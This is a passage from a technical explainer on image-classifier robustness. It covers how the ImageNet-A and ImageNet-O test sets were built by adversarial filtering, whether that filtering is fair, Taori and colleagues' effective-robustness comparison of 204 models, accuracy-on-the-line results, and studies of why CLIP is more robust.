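3. Run two ResNet-50s. Both had trained on ImageNet. The researchers fine-tuned one of them on the 200 classes and, for the other, simply ignored its scores for the remaining 800. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph, namely the four corners, the centre and their mirror images. The researchers deleted the photograph if any crop received the correct label, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.
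4. Limit repeated mistakes. Some confusions, such as Persian cat and lynx, were far more common than others, so the researchers kept at most 15 photographs of each.
5. Select by hand. Graduate students memorised the classes and spent several months picking clear photographs that show an object from only one of them.

Dragonflies show how much each step removed.

| Stage | Photographs left | Share of the previous stage |
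|---|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 | |
| Filter with the ResNet-50s | 8,925 | 11% |
| At most 15 per confusion | 1,452 | 16% |
| Selection by hand | 80 | 6% |

About one dragonfly photograph in a thousand ended up in the test set. Hendrycks and colleagues say they could have selected hundreds more with more time, so many of the photographs rejected in the last step were usable. The shortlist had 1,452 photographs, with a limit of 15 for each wrong label, so the networks must have mistaken dragonflies for at least 97 different things.

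ImageNet-A is far from ImageNet as measured by FID, a feature distance that the LAION-C paper also uses. The FID between ImageNet-A and ImageNet's validation set is about 50, compared with only about 1 between the validation set and ImageNet's private test set. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly.

### Which methods help

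The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-A. All the networks trained on ImageNet, in two cases after pretraining on another collection.

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.2% |
| with adversarial training | 1.7% |
| with style transfer | 2.3% |
| with AugMix | 3.8% |
| with Cutout | 4.4% |
| with Mixup | 6.6% |
| with CutMix | 7.3% |
| with Places365 pretraining | 1.6% |
| with ImageNet-21K pretraining | 11.4% |
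| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 10.2% |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.6% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-small | 19.1% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

Cutout hides random patches of the training photographs, Mixup blends two photographs and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one photograph onto another. Places365 is a large collection of scene pictures. Res2Net is a ResNet with redesigned blocks of layers, and DeiT is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with heavy augmentation.

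Different methods help on ImageNet-A than on renditions. Style transfer lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R by more than 5 points but raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 points. ImageNet-21K pretraining did almost nothing for renditions but added 9 points on ImageNet-A, more than any augmentation. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports results for two versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in augmentation. The one with DeepAugment and AugMix scores 46.8% on ImageNet-R and 3.9% on ImageNet-A. The other, with CutMix and a related method called MoEx, scores 35.5% and 8.0%. Which network appears more robust therefore depends on the test set.

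Training on ImageNet-A itself doesn't help either. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of the photographs, and its accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%. Fine-tuning on the distortions in LAION-C, by contrast, raised one model's accuracy by tens of points. A distortion looks much the same in every picture, so a network can learn to handle it. The photographs in ImageNet-A probably have too little in common for that, and the 6,000 used for training amount to only about 30 per class.

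Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that better network designs are the most promising route. Res2Net-50 supports this, since it has seven times ResNet-50's accuracy. The transformers are harder to judge. DeiT-small is about as large as Res2Net-50 and scores 4.5 points higher, but its training included Mixup, which alone added more than 4 points to ResNet-50's accuracy.

### What the networks mistake for what

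After looking at tens of thousands of filtered photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues describe several kinds of mistake.

Some errors come from the background. Networks associate wood with nails, snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys, so they may predict the associated object when it is missing from the photograph. A hummingbird feeder alone is often enough for a network to predict "hummingbird".

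Other mistakes come from colour and texture. In one example, a network labels a photograph "banana" with high confidence, but gives the correct label once the colours are changed. Networks also overgeneralise from an object's shape. They label thin lines that radiate from a point as a harvestman, a long-legged relative of the spiders, and label bicycles or even just circles as tricycles.

The answers can be erratic as well. For different pictures of the same swimming alligator, classifiers answered "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

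These impressions come from browsing, supported by heatmaps of the areas that influenced an answer, and don't show how common each mistake is. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), who are not the team behind LAION-C, made a rough count in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*. They drew heatmaps for 100 random ImageNet-A photographs, using a ResNeXt-50 that classified only six correctly. In about 70% of the misclassified photographs, the highlighted area did not touch the object.

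### Small objects and busy backgrounds

Li and colleagues noticed that many objects in ImageNet-A are small and surrounded by other things, often in an unusual setting, such as a stingray on a beach. To test how much this matters, they had ten volunteers draw a box around the object in each photograph, then gave the networks only the contents of the box.

| Network | Whole photograph | Object only |
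|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.8% | 29.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 59.6% |

EfficientNet-B7 is a large convolutional network, and AdvProp is a form of adversarial training.

ResNeXt-50 was not used in the filtering and gained as much as ResNet-50, which suggests that cropping itself improves accuracy. ResNet-50's gain alone would be weak evidence, because the filter had removed every picture it classified correctly, so almost any change to the pictures would have raised its score from zero.

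Cropping removes the background and enlarges the object to fill the network's input. Li and colleagues separated these effects by sorting the crops by size and feeding them to ResNet-50 at roughly their original scale. ResNet-50 then classified 16.9% of them correctly, so about two thirds of its gain from cropping came from removing the background and one third from enlarging the object.

A volunteer's box also shows which object in the picture to label, and nobody provides such boxes in ordinary use. Li and colleagues therefore tried object detectors, which are networks that find and label each object. They trained the detectors on ImageNet photographs with boxes and took the most confident label as the answer. A detector built on ResNeXt-101 got 22.3% right, compared with 7.4% for ResNeXt-101 alone at the same image size. With EfficientNet-B7 and AdvProp, detection raised accuracy from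 44.7% to 54.0%. The networks can evidently recognise quite a few of these objects but fail to pick them out from the rest of the picture.

Taesiri and colleagues found an even simpler remedy, enlarging every photograph and keeping only the middle. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58% and a vision transformer's from 9.6% to 24.7%. The second result is slightly above the 24.1% of a transformer that other researchers had trained specifically for robustness.

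The trick works because the objects in ImageNet-A are mostly near the centre. Taesiri and colleagues tried up to 36 sizes at each of nine positions and counted a photograph as solved at a position if any size gave the right answer. The share of photographs solved was about 25 points higher at the centre than at the worst position on ImageNet-A, but only about 1 to 5 points higher on ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. A training method could therefore improve a network's score on ImageNet-A just by making the network concentrate on the middle of the picture, without making it better at recognising unusual objects.

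The filter may have caused part of this. Its ten crops covered different parts of each photograph, but all at the usual scale, so a photograph that ResNet-50 could have recognised only after zooming in would have passed the filter.

Framing explains only part of the difficulty. Even with the best of the 36 most useful crops, chosen using the correct label, ResNet-50 classifies only 55.7% of ImageNet-A correctly. Random guessing with 36 tries and 200 classes would reach 18%.

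Li and colleagues also made ImageNet-A-Plus, a test set in which framing should matter less. They dropped photographs with very small objects, removed those that ResNet-50 recognised after cropping, and cropped the rest so that the object fills about as much of the picture as it usually does in ImageNet. The best network got 49.6% of the remaining 3,286 photographs right.

They then tested people on 600 of these photographs. Four volunteers studied three example pictures per class, and the two who reached 90% on ordinary ImageNet photographs took the test. They scored 79.5% and 76.7%, and at least one of them was right on 92% of the photographs. People are still far ahead of those networks, but by less than the 90% estimate for ImageNet-A would suggest. These scores are not directly comparable with that estimate, because ImageNet-A-Plus passed through the filter a second time and the graduate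 students had memorised the classes.

### The knee

Accuracy on most shifted test sets rises steadily with accuracy on ImageNet, but Taori and colleagues found a different pattern on ImageNet-A. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above ResNet-50, each additional point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues call this sharp bend in the plot a "knee". On ImageNetV2, each additional point on ImageNet brought only about 1.1 points.

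Simple arithmetic produces such a knee. Suppose ResNet-50 gets 90% of a large pool of photographs right, and the filter keeps the other 10%. Suppose also that the photographs have a fixed order of difficulty, so that a better network gets right everything a worse one does and a little more. Any network worse than ResNet-50 then scores 0% on the filtered set. A network that scores 91% on the pool scores 10% on the filtered set, and one that scores 92% on the pool scores 20%. Above 90%, each extra point on the pool adds ten points on the filtered set, because the filtered set contains a tenth of the pool.

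Real networks don't fail in such a neat order, which is why even AlexNet gets 1.8% of ImageNet-A right. Hand selection and the 15% rule also make the real test set more complicated than the example. But the example shows that rapid progress on ImageNet-A can happen without any special advance in robustness. To judge whether a network has effective robustness on this test set, we have to compare it with the bent line.

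Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtering does not necessarily make a test harder, since the test may be hard only for the models that existed when it was built. They cite SWAG, an adversarially filtered set of multiple-choice questions from language research about what happens next in a described situation. When SWAG was published, the best model got 59% right and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new language model called BERT scored 86%.

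### Is the filter fair?

Filtering with one network's mistakes puts that network, and any network that makes similar mistakes, at a disadvantage. An invented example with 1,000 photographs and four classifiers shows how large the effect can be. A gets 800 right, and we keep the 200 it gets wrong. B is a close relative of A and fails on 140 of those. C has a different design and fails on 100. D also has a different design but is weaker overall, and it fails on 110.

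| Classifier | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Accuracy on the 200 that A got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 30% |
| C | 80% | 50% |
| D | 75% | 45% |

Classifiers A, B and C are equally good, but their scores on the filtered set span 50 percentage points. D is the worst of the four, yet it scores higher than B on this set. If we had filtered with C instead, C would score 0% and A would score 50%.

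Traces of this appear in the real scores. The pretrained ResNet-50 that Li and colleagues tested gets exactly 0% of ImageNet-A right, while the one that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch gets 2.17%, although the two should be equally good on ordinary photographs. The smaller ResNet-18 gets 1.15%, and AlexNet gets 1.77%, even though AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet is 13 points lower than ResNet-18's. All of these scores are so low that they only hint at the direction of the effect.

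*ImageNet-Hard* describes a much more extreme case. Taesiri and colleagues ran a large CLIP model on 324 croppings of each photograph or drawing from several existing test sets, and kept the pictures that the model misclassified in every cropping. After they removed doubtful labels, 10,980 pictures remained. That CLIP model gets 1.9% of them right, and a version of it for larger images gets 2.0%. AlexNet gets 7.3%, ResNet-50 14.7%, and the best network, an EfficientNet, 39.0%. On ImageNet-A, the same CLIP model scores 71.3% and AlexNet less than 2%. CLIP's low score on ImageNet-Hard reflects how the pictures were selected and doesn't show that AlexNet is the better classifier, but smaller distortions of the same kind are easy to miss.

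The most systematic study comes from language research. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four sets of questions with each of 18 language models, then tested all 18 models on every filtered version. Two sets are about whether one sentence follows from another, and the other two are multiple-choice questions that require common sense.

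AFLite is a filter that trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, using a model's internal features for each question. It removes the questions that most of these classifiers get right, and repeats the process until few such questions remain.

Filtering with a stronger model produced a harder test. On one of the sentence tasks, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But the ranking of the 18 models changed with the filter. Nearly every model dropped several places when Phang and colleagues used it as the filter, and none rose.

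Some of the reshuffling is expected because all models score between 35% and 45%, so a few questions either way will change their order, as Phang and colleagues point out. That doesn't explain why models fall in particular on the sets they were used to filter. We can't assume the effect is the same size on ImageNet-A, which uses a different filter from AFLite and contains photographs rather than text. The direction is probably the same, since it follows from the selection itself.

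Phang and colleagues also found that the stronger the filter model, the more the five people who had labelled each question in the two sentence tasks disagreed about the questions that remained. Filtering does not separate difficult examples from those with doubtful labels. If a user has tagged a picture of a van as "ambulance", a good classifier's answer will differ from the tag, and the filter will keep the picture as one of the classifier's mistakes.

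The graduate students selected the photographs by hand, which protects ImageNet-A against this, apparently quite well. Li and colleagues' volunteers removed only 127 of the 7,500 photographs. These showed objects of several classes or nothing recognisable as the labelled object. One photograph labelled "ambulance", for instance, contained no ambulance. However, the volunteers knew the labels, and people are more inclined to accept a label they have already seen.

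Hendrycks and colleagues defend their filter by pointing out that networks not used in it also misclassify most of the photographs. DenseNet-121 gets 2.2% right and VGG-16 gets 2.6%. Even DeiT-base, which lacks ResNet-style convolutional layers, gets only 28.2%, compared with about 90% for ordinary classifiers on normal photographs of these classes. They note that this result was not guaranteed, because in language research BERT's mistakes had not carried over reliably even to a weaker model.

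The defence supports the claim that ImageNet-trained networks share weaknesses, but it doesn't make comparisons between them fair. DeiT-base leads ResNet-50 by 26 points, and we can't tell how much of that lead comes from being a better classifier and how much from being different from ResNet-50. The same doubt applies to the conclusion that new designs help more than new data, because a ResNet-50 trained on more data still has the same design. Comparisons between two networks that are both very different from ResNet-50 are safer.

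Phang and colleagues recommend testing many different models and not using the filter model's own score to show how hard a test is. They also suggest filtering with several models, which should spread the disadvantage across those models but would not fix doubtful labels. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used five models from three companies and built its 544 simple prompts from questions that at least one of them got wrong in four tries.

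### ImageNet-O

Hendrycks and colleagues used the same idea to build ImageNet-O, the test set of objects from classes the classifier has not learned. They took the full ImageNet collection, removed the usual 1,000 classes, and kept pictures that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. They then selected 2,000 clear pictures by hand.

The test compares a classifier's confidence on these pictures with its confidence on known objects, namely the 10,000 ImageNet validation images of 200 chosen classes. Suppose we flag every picture for which the classifier's confidence is below some threshold. Then

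precision = flagged unknown pictures / all flagged pictures,

recall = flagged unknown pictures / all unknown pictures.

Raising the threshold flags more pictures, which increases recall but usually lowers precision. The score is the area under the curve of precision against recall (AUPR). It is 100% if every unknown picture receives lower confidence than every known one. If confidence were random, precision would be about 2,000 / 12,000 at every threshold, so the chance score is 16.67%.

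ResNet-50 scores 16.2%, slightly worse than chance, which is expected because the filter selected pictures on which ResNet-50 had high confidence. Res2Net-152 reaches 23.9% and DeiT-base 24.8%. Three other ways of detecting unknown objects brought no substantial improvement. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raises ResNet-50's score to 21.9%, but that collection overlaps with ImageNet-O, so the objects were no longer unknown to the model.

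### Scores since then

Larger training collections soon raised ImageNet-A scores far above those in the original study. Li and colleagues cite 83.7% for EfficientNet-L2, a very large network that, according to Taori and colleagues, was trained on 300 million additional pictures collected by Google. The CLIP model in *ImageNet-Hard* reaches 71.3% without training on ImageNet. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, CLIP, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer called ViT-B/32 all get 75% to 76% right. Comparing CLIP with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A is unfair, because the photographs were selected for being ones ResNet-50 got wrong. But ViT-B/32 wasn't used in the filtering and still scores only 9.6%, so most of CLIP's lead can't be due to the filter.

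Li and colleagues warn that pictures collected from the web may come from sources similar to ImageNet-A's. Flickr and iNaturalist are public, so a model that learned from web pictures may have been trained on some of the test photographs or on others from the same users.

ImageNet-A is among the test sets in *IronViT*, where PE-Core and SigLIP2 had the best average. *Perception Encoder* reports that its own model family, which was not trained on ImageNet, averages 86.6% on tests of ImageNet robustness.

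Networks trained on less data can still score near zero on ImageNet-A. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) describes a method in which a language model guides the training of an image network. The method raises accuracy on ImageNet-A from 1.92% to 2.94%, averaged over three random seeds, and on ImageNet-R from 10.6% to 15.0%. The gain on ImageNet-A is about one percentage point, in the low range where accuracy rises slowly as classifiers improve and where AlexNet scores 1.8%.

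## A comparison of 204 models on natural and artificial shifts

Style transfer helps a ResNet-50 with the renditions in ImageNet-R but hardly with the photographs in ImageNet-A, while pretraining on ImageNet-21K does the reverse. One test set therefore can't show whether a method makes classifiers more robust in general. Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions, which took about a billion predictions. They found that accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs closely predicts accuracy on most natural shifts, and that methods designed to improve robustness rarely change that relationship.

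### The models and the tests

The classifiers fall into three groups. The 78 standard models, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, trained only on ImageNet's usual photographs and without any special measure against distribution shift. Another 86 use such a measure, for example data augmentation or adversarial training. The remaining 30 trained on much more data, such as a billion Instagram pictures or Google's JFT-300M. (The published counts add up to 194, not 204.)

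Most of the test conditions are artificial. They include 38 corruptions at five severities each, though many distortions are counted twice, once as applied in memory and once as saved in ImageNet-C's compressed files. They also include images repainted by style transfer or altered by four kinds of adversarial attack.

The natural shifts include ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and three other test sets. ObjectNet contains crowd-sourced photographs of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so a classifier can't rely on an object's usual surroundings. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Ali Borji has pointed out possible label problems in ObjectNet but found that accuracy still drops substantially after accounting for them.

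The other two, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, consist of video frames. Each example is an "anchor" frame and up to 20 neighbouring frames that look almost the same to people. Taori and colleagues compared accuracy on ImageNet photographs with accuracy on the anchor frames to test the move from photographs to video. To test consistency, they compared accuracy on the anchor frames with a stricter score that counts an example as correct only if the classifier gets every frame in the group right.

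### Effective and relative robustness

Suppose classifier A's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on a shifted one, and classifier B's falls from 90% to 76%. B is more accurate under shift, but it loses 14 points while A loses only 5. Taori and colleagues use this example to argue that accuracy under shift is a poor measure of robustness, because a classifier can score well on the shifted set just by being good at classifying images in general.

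The size of the drop in accuracy is misleading too, because a program that guesses at random loses no accuracy under a shift. We need to compare a classifier's drop with that of an ordinary classifier with the same standard accuracy.

Taori and colleagues estimate this from the standard models. They first convert every accuracy a to its logit,

logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)),

which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 98% to 99%, for example, counts about as much as going from 50% to 67%. They then fit a straight line through the standard models on this scale, much as Recht and colleagues did with the bell curve. If the line has slope w and intercept b, the expected accuracy under shift for a model with standard accuracy x is β(x), where

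logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b.

Effective robustness is the accuracy beyond this expectation,

ρ(f) = acc_2(f) − β(acc_1(f)),

where acc_1 is accuracy on the standard test set and acc_2 is accuracy on the shifted one. For test sets with fewer classes than ImageNet, acc_1 covers only ImageNet images of the matching classes.

In the example, suppose ordinary models that start at 80% fall to 69%, and those that start at 90% fall to 83%. Then A has an effective robustness of +6 points and B has −7. A third classifier that falls from 98% to 95% has the smallest drop of the three, but it is slightly less robust than expected, because an ordinary model on the same line would fall only to about 96%.

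A method can raise effective robustness and still be useless, if it lowers standard accuracy a lot and accuracy under shift a little less. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness. If f′ is the model with the method and f the same model without it,

τ(f′) = acc_2(f′) − acc_2(f).

A useful method should make both ρ and τ positive.

### What the 204 models showed

The line fits the standard models very well on most of the natural shifts. The share of the variation it explains (r²) is 1.00 on ImageNetV2 after rounding, 0.95 on both ObjectNet and the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 on the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust. Taori and colleagues attribute the weaker fit on YTBB-Robust mainly to its classes, which don't match ImageNet's well. The line for ImageNet-A bends because of the dataset's filter.

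Even with an r² of 1.00, models can differ slightly from the line. On ImageNetV2, GoogLeNet is 1 point above the line and a wide version of ResNet-101 is 0.9 points below it. The table compares some other models, with the average over all corruptions in the third column.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.77 |
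| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.53 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.08 |
| EfficientNet-B8 with AdvProp | 85.4% | 71.9% | 0.51 |
| ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes | 76.2% | 47.3% | 2.09 |
| ResNeXt-101 with Instagram pretraining | 85.1% | 64.8% | 1.54 |
| Wide ResNet-101 with ImageNet-21K pretraining | 84.8% | 63.4% | −1.35 |
| ResNet-101 with JFT-300M pretraining | 79.2% | 53.5% | −0.23 |

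DeepAugment with AugMix raises ResNet-50's accuracy on corruptions by almost 17 points, but raises its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by only 0.7 points. Even that small gain is doubtful, because another ordinary ResNet-50 in the study has an effective robustness of −0.36.

Training on more data is the only intervention that helps on several natural shifts, and it doesn't always work. The ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M is slightly below the line, while EfficientNet-L2, also trained on JFT-300M, is above it. EfficientNet-L2 has an ImageNet accuracy of 88.3%, for which the line predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2. The actual drop is 7.5 points, so its effective robustness is only 1.1 points, despite hundreds of times more training data.

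Taori and colleagues also trained models on subsets of ImageNet, with between a half and a thirty-second of the images, or with 500, 250 or 125 of the classes. Less data lowered accuracy on both test sets, but the models stayed on the line. The amount of data alone doesn't seem to change effective robustness, though it could start to matter in collections larger than ImageNet. Taori and colleagues suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels may explain why some large collections help and others don't.

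The results for adversarially trained models show why both measures are necessary. In the consistency tests, these models have an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. The ResNet-50 versions have an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points, respectively. Adversarially trained models are unusually consistent for their accuracy, but an ordinary ResNet-50 would still get more of the video examples right.

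### Do gains on corruptions carry over?

If artificial tests were good substitutes for natural ones, models with high effective robustness on corruptions should also have it on natural shifts. Taori and colleagues measured this, excluding the standard models. The correlation (r) between average robustness to corruptions and effective robustness is only 0.24 on ImageNetV2 and about zero (−0.01) on ObjectNet. It is higher on the anchor frames of the two video sets, at 0.61 and 0.52, possibly because video frames have some of the same defects as corrupted pictures. The correlation between robustness to adversarial attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is −0.05.

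Individual corruptions sometimes predict more than the average does. For brightness changes in the published ImageNet-C files, the correlation with ImageNetV2 is 0.56. But training on pictures with altered brightness doesn't produce effective robustness on ImageNetV2, where a ResNet-50 trained this way scores −0.28. Similarly, a model trained on pictures with altered colour saturation loses only 1 point when the saturation changes, compared with 12 for an ordinary model. But it loses 18 points on the video consistency test, compared with 19 for the ordinary model.

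*The Many Faces of Robustness* disputes the conclusion that artificial tests are a poor guide to robustness on natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues were responding to an early version of the 204-model study, which had results only for ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Vid-Robust. They argue that DeepAugment and AugMix improve accuracy both on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-R, which contains no programmatically altered images. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on Real Blurry Images, their small set of blurry photographs from Flickr. They conclude that ImageNet-C is a controlled proxy for real-world robustness, and that standard accuracy is a strong but not decisive predictor of accuracy under shift.

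Taori and colleagues replied by adding ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their own comparison, and they confirmed the gain. With DeepAugment and AugMix, a ResNeXt-101 has an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, and a ResNet-50 has 10.2. Models with extra training data reach up to 29.1 points, but some of those pretrained on ImageNet-21K or on YFCC, a collection of Flickr pictures, are near zero or below. An adversarially trained network with layers that remove noise from its features reaches 22.7 points, with a relative robustness of 5.7. DeepAugment brings no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

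The correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-R is again weak, at 0.35. But it rises to 0.76 among models that use DeepAugment, AugMix or another robustness method besides adversarial training. For these models, results on corruptions predict results on renditions fairly well.

The two teams now agree on most of the measurements but still disagree about how well corruption tests measure robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues think the gains on ImageNet-R and real blur validate artificial tests in general, whereas Taori and colleagues hold that an average over many corruptions is not a comprehensive measure of robustness. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than either team's main claim. Gains on corruptions carry over to some shifts that change texture and fine detail, but not to ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, or the French shop fronts that Hendrycks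 and colleagues tested themselves.

The two teams also interpret the results on extra data differently. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise how little ImageNet-21K helps on ImageNet-R, while Taori and colleagues emphasise the large gains from Instagram pictures. Both teams admit that the Instagram pictures may include many renditions.

### When the linear trend holds

Effective robustness is meaningful only if ordinary models follow a line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models on several tasks to find out how common such lines are. The models included older methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives a picture the label of the most similar training pictures. They plotted accuracy on the bell-curve scale that Recht and colleagues used.

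| Trained on | Tested on | r² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of its test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with ImageNet pictures | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite pictures from 2002 to 2013 | satellite pictures from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap pictures | other camera traps, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
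| Camera-trap pictures | other camera traps, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |

In tests on CIFAR-10.2, changing the hyperparameters, stopping training early or using as little as 1% of the training data moved models along the line but not off it. Even nearest neighbours and other old methods were on the same line as modern networks.

Miller and colleagues also give a simple model in which such a line appears. Suppose there are two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and each picture is a list of d numbers. The pictures of class y scatter around the point y·μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x, and its accuracy is

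acc = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)),

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Now let the shift multiply μ by a, move it a distance b in a random direction Δ, and multiply σ by g. The accuracy becomes

acc′ = Φ((a/g) · θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) + (b/(gσ)) · θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

With many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed θ, so the last term is close to zero (it shrinks like 1/√d). On the bell-curve scale, each classifier's new accuracy is therefore about a/g times its old one, and the classifiers all lie close to one line with slope a/g.

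The derivation also implies that the linear relationship fails if θ depends on Δ, for example because a model's pretraining data contained pictures like those in the shifted test set, or if the shift changes the shape of the scatter as well as its size. Gaussian noise changes the shape because it adds equal variation in every direction, whereas real pictures vary much more in some directions than in others. The noise swamps the directions in which pictures vary little, and classifiers that depend on those directions lose the most accuracy.

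Gaussian noise indeed gave one of the weakest linear fits for models trained on CIFAR-10, with an r² of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues used noise whose covariance matched that of the images, r² rose to 0.93. This is good evidence for the explanation, although the theoretical model can't explain why fog, which also changes the images a lot, gives an almost perfect line.

The clearest exception is Camelyon17, a set of microscope pictures of breast cancer tissue. Models must tell whether a picture contains tumour tissue, and the shifted test pictures come from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove this variation, and strong data augmentation only reduced it.

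### Why CLIP is above the line

CLIP was much more accurate on shifted test sets than the ImageNet trend would predict. The textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes OpenAI's comparison of CLIP with a ResNet-101 of the same ImageNet accuracy. The ResNet-101 did much worse as the test pictures became less like ImageNet's, while CLIP stayed fairly accurate. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP models lose about 6 points on ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lose about 12.

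CLIP trains on more pictures than ordinary classifiers do, and they come from different sources. It also learns from captions, uses a contrastive loss (which pulls matching pictures and captions together and pushes others apart), and classifies with written prompts such as "a photo of a dog". Fang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences.

To test the effect of the captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They then trained one network on the captions, as in CLIP, and another on the class labels of the same photographs. Both followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's CLIP text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

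They also tried the reverse, keeping the varied pictures and removing most of the language. They trained a network on about 15 million captioned pictures from YFCC without using the captions. The training method, SimCLR, teaches a network to match altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned the network as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

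The prompts and the contrastive loss did not explain the gain either. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and it rose by as much as replacing some answers with random guesses would raise it. Models trained on ImageNet pictures with contrastive methods stayed close to the usual line. Fang and colleagues conclude that the gain comes mainly from a more diverse set of training pictures, and that captions help mostly by making such a set easy to collect.

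The experiments support this explanation, but they are small compared with CLIP. The best model trained on the recovered captions alone gets 31.5% on ImageNet, so the experiments would have missed a benefit of language that appears only in much better models. The case against training set size depends largely on the experiments with parts of ImageNet, which used at most 1.28 million pictures. Larger collections provide some support, though. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) found that changing the source of the pretraining pictures can improve effective robustness, and *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) cites its finding that more pretraining data doesn't necessarily do so.

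*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) measures effective robustness separately for visual factors such as shape and pattern. CLIP models trained on LAION follow different trends from those trained on WIT, OpenAI's private dataset, and neither dataset is better on every factor. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) proposes counting the training images associated with each factor, so that researchers can spot likely weaknesses before training a model.

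### Which test set should count as standard?

The line for ImageNet models predicts accuracy on other test sets from accuracy on ImageNet. That is reasonable for models trained on ImageNet, but a CLIP model may never have trained on it. For such a model, ImageNet is itself a shifted test set. The model may score lower on ImageNet than on pictures like its own training data, and the line then underestimates its accuracy on other test sets.

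Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of standard test set can reverse which models look more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line and looked more robust when ImageNet was the standard test set, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was held-out YFCC pictures.

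Their remedy is to predict accuracy under shift from both standard test sets at once. If x is accuracy on ImageNet and y is accuracy on pictures from the other training collection, the baseline becomes

logit(β(x, y)) = w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b.

Shi and colleagues fitted a plane in a plot with three axes, instead of a line, to models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million LAION pictures, or on mixtures of the two. On ImageNet-R, r² rose from 0.22 with the line to 0.98 with the plane. The average effective robustness of the LAION models over four shifted sets fell from 5.96 points to zero, and that of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 to 0.77.

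Part of this fall comes from the method itself. The LAION models were among those used to fit the plane, and the difference between x and y largely indicates which collection a model trained on, so the plane can account for an advantage they all share. Models left out of the fit provide a fairer test. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, which suggests that the plane captures something general. But 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R, and CLIP models that were fine-tuned on ImageNet and then averaged with their original weights still had 4.7 points on average.

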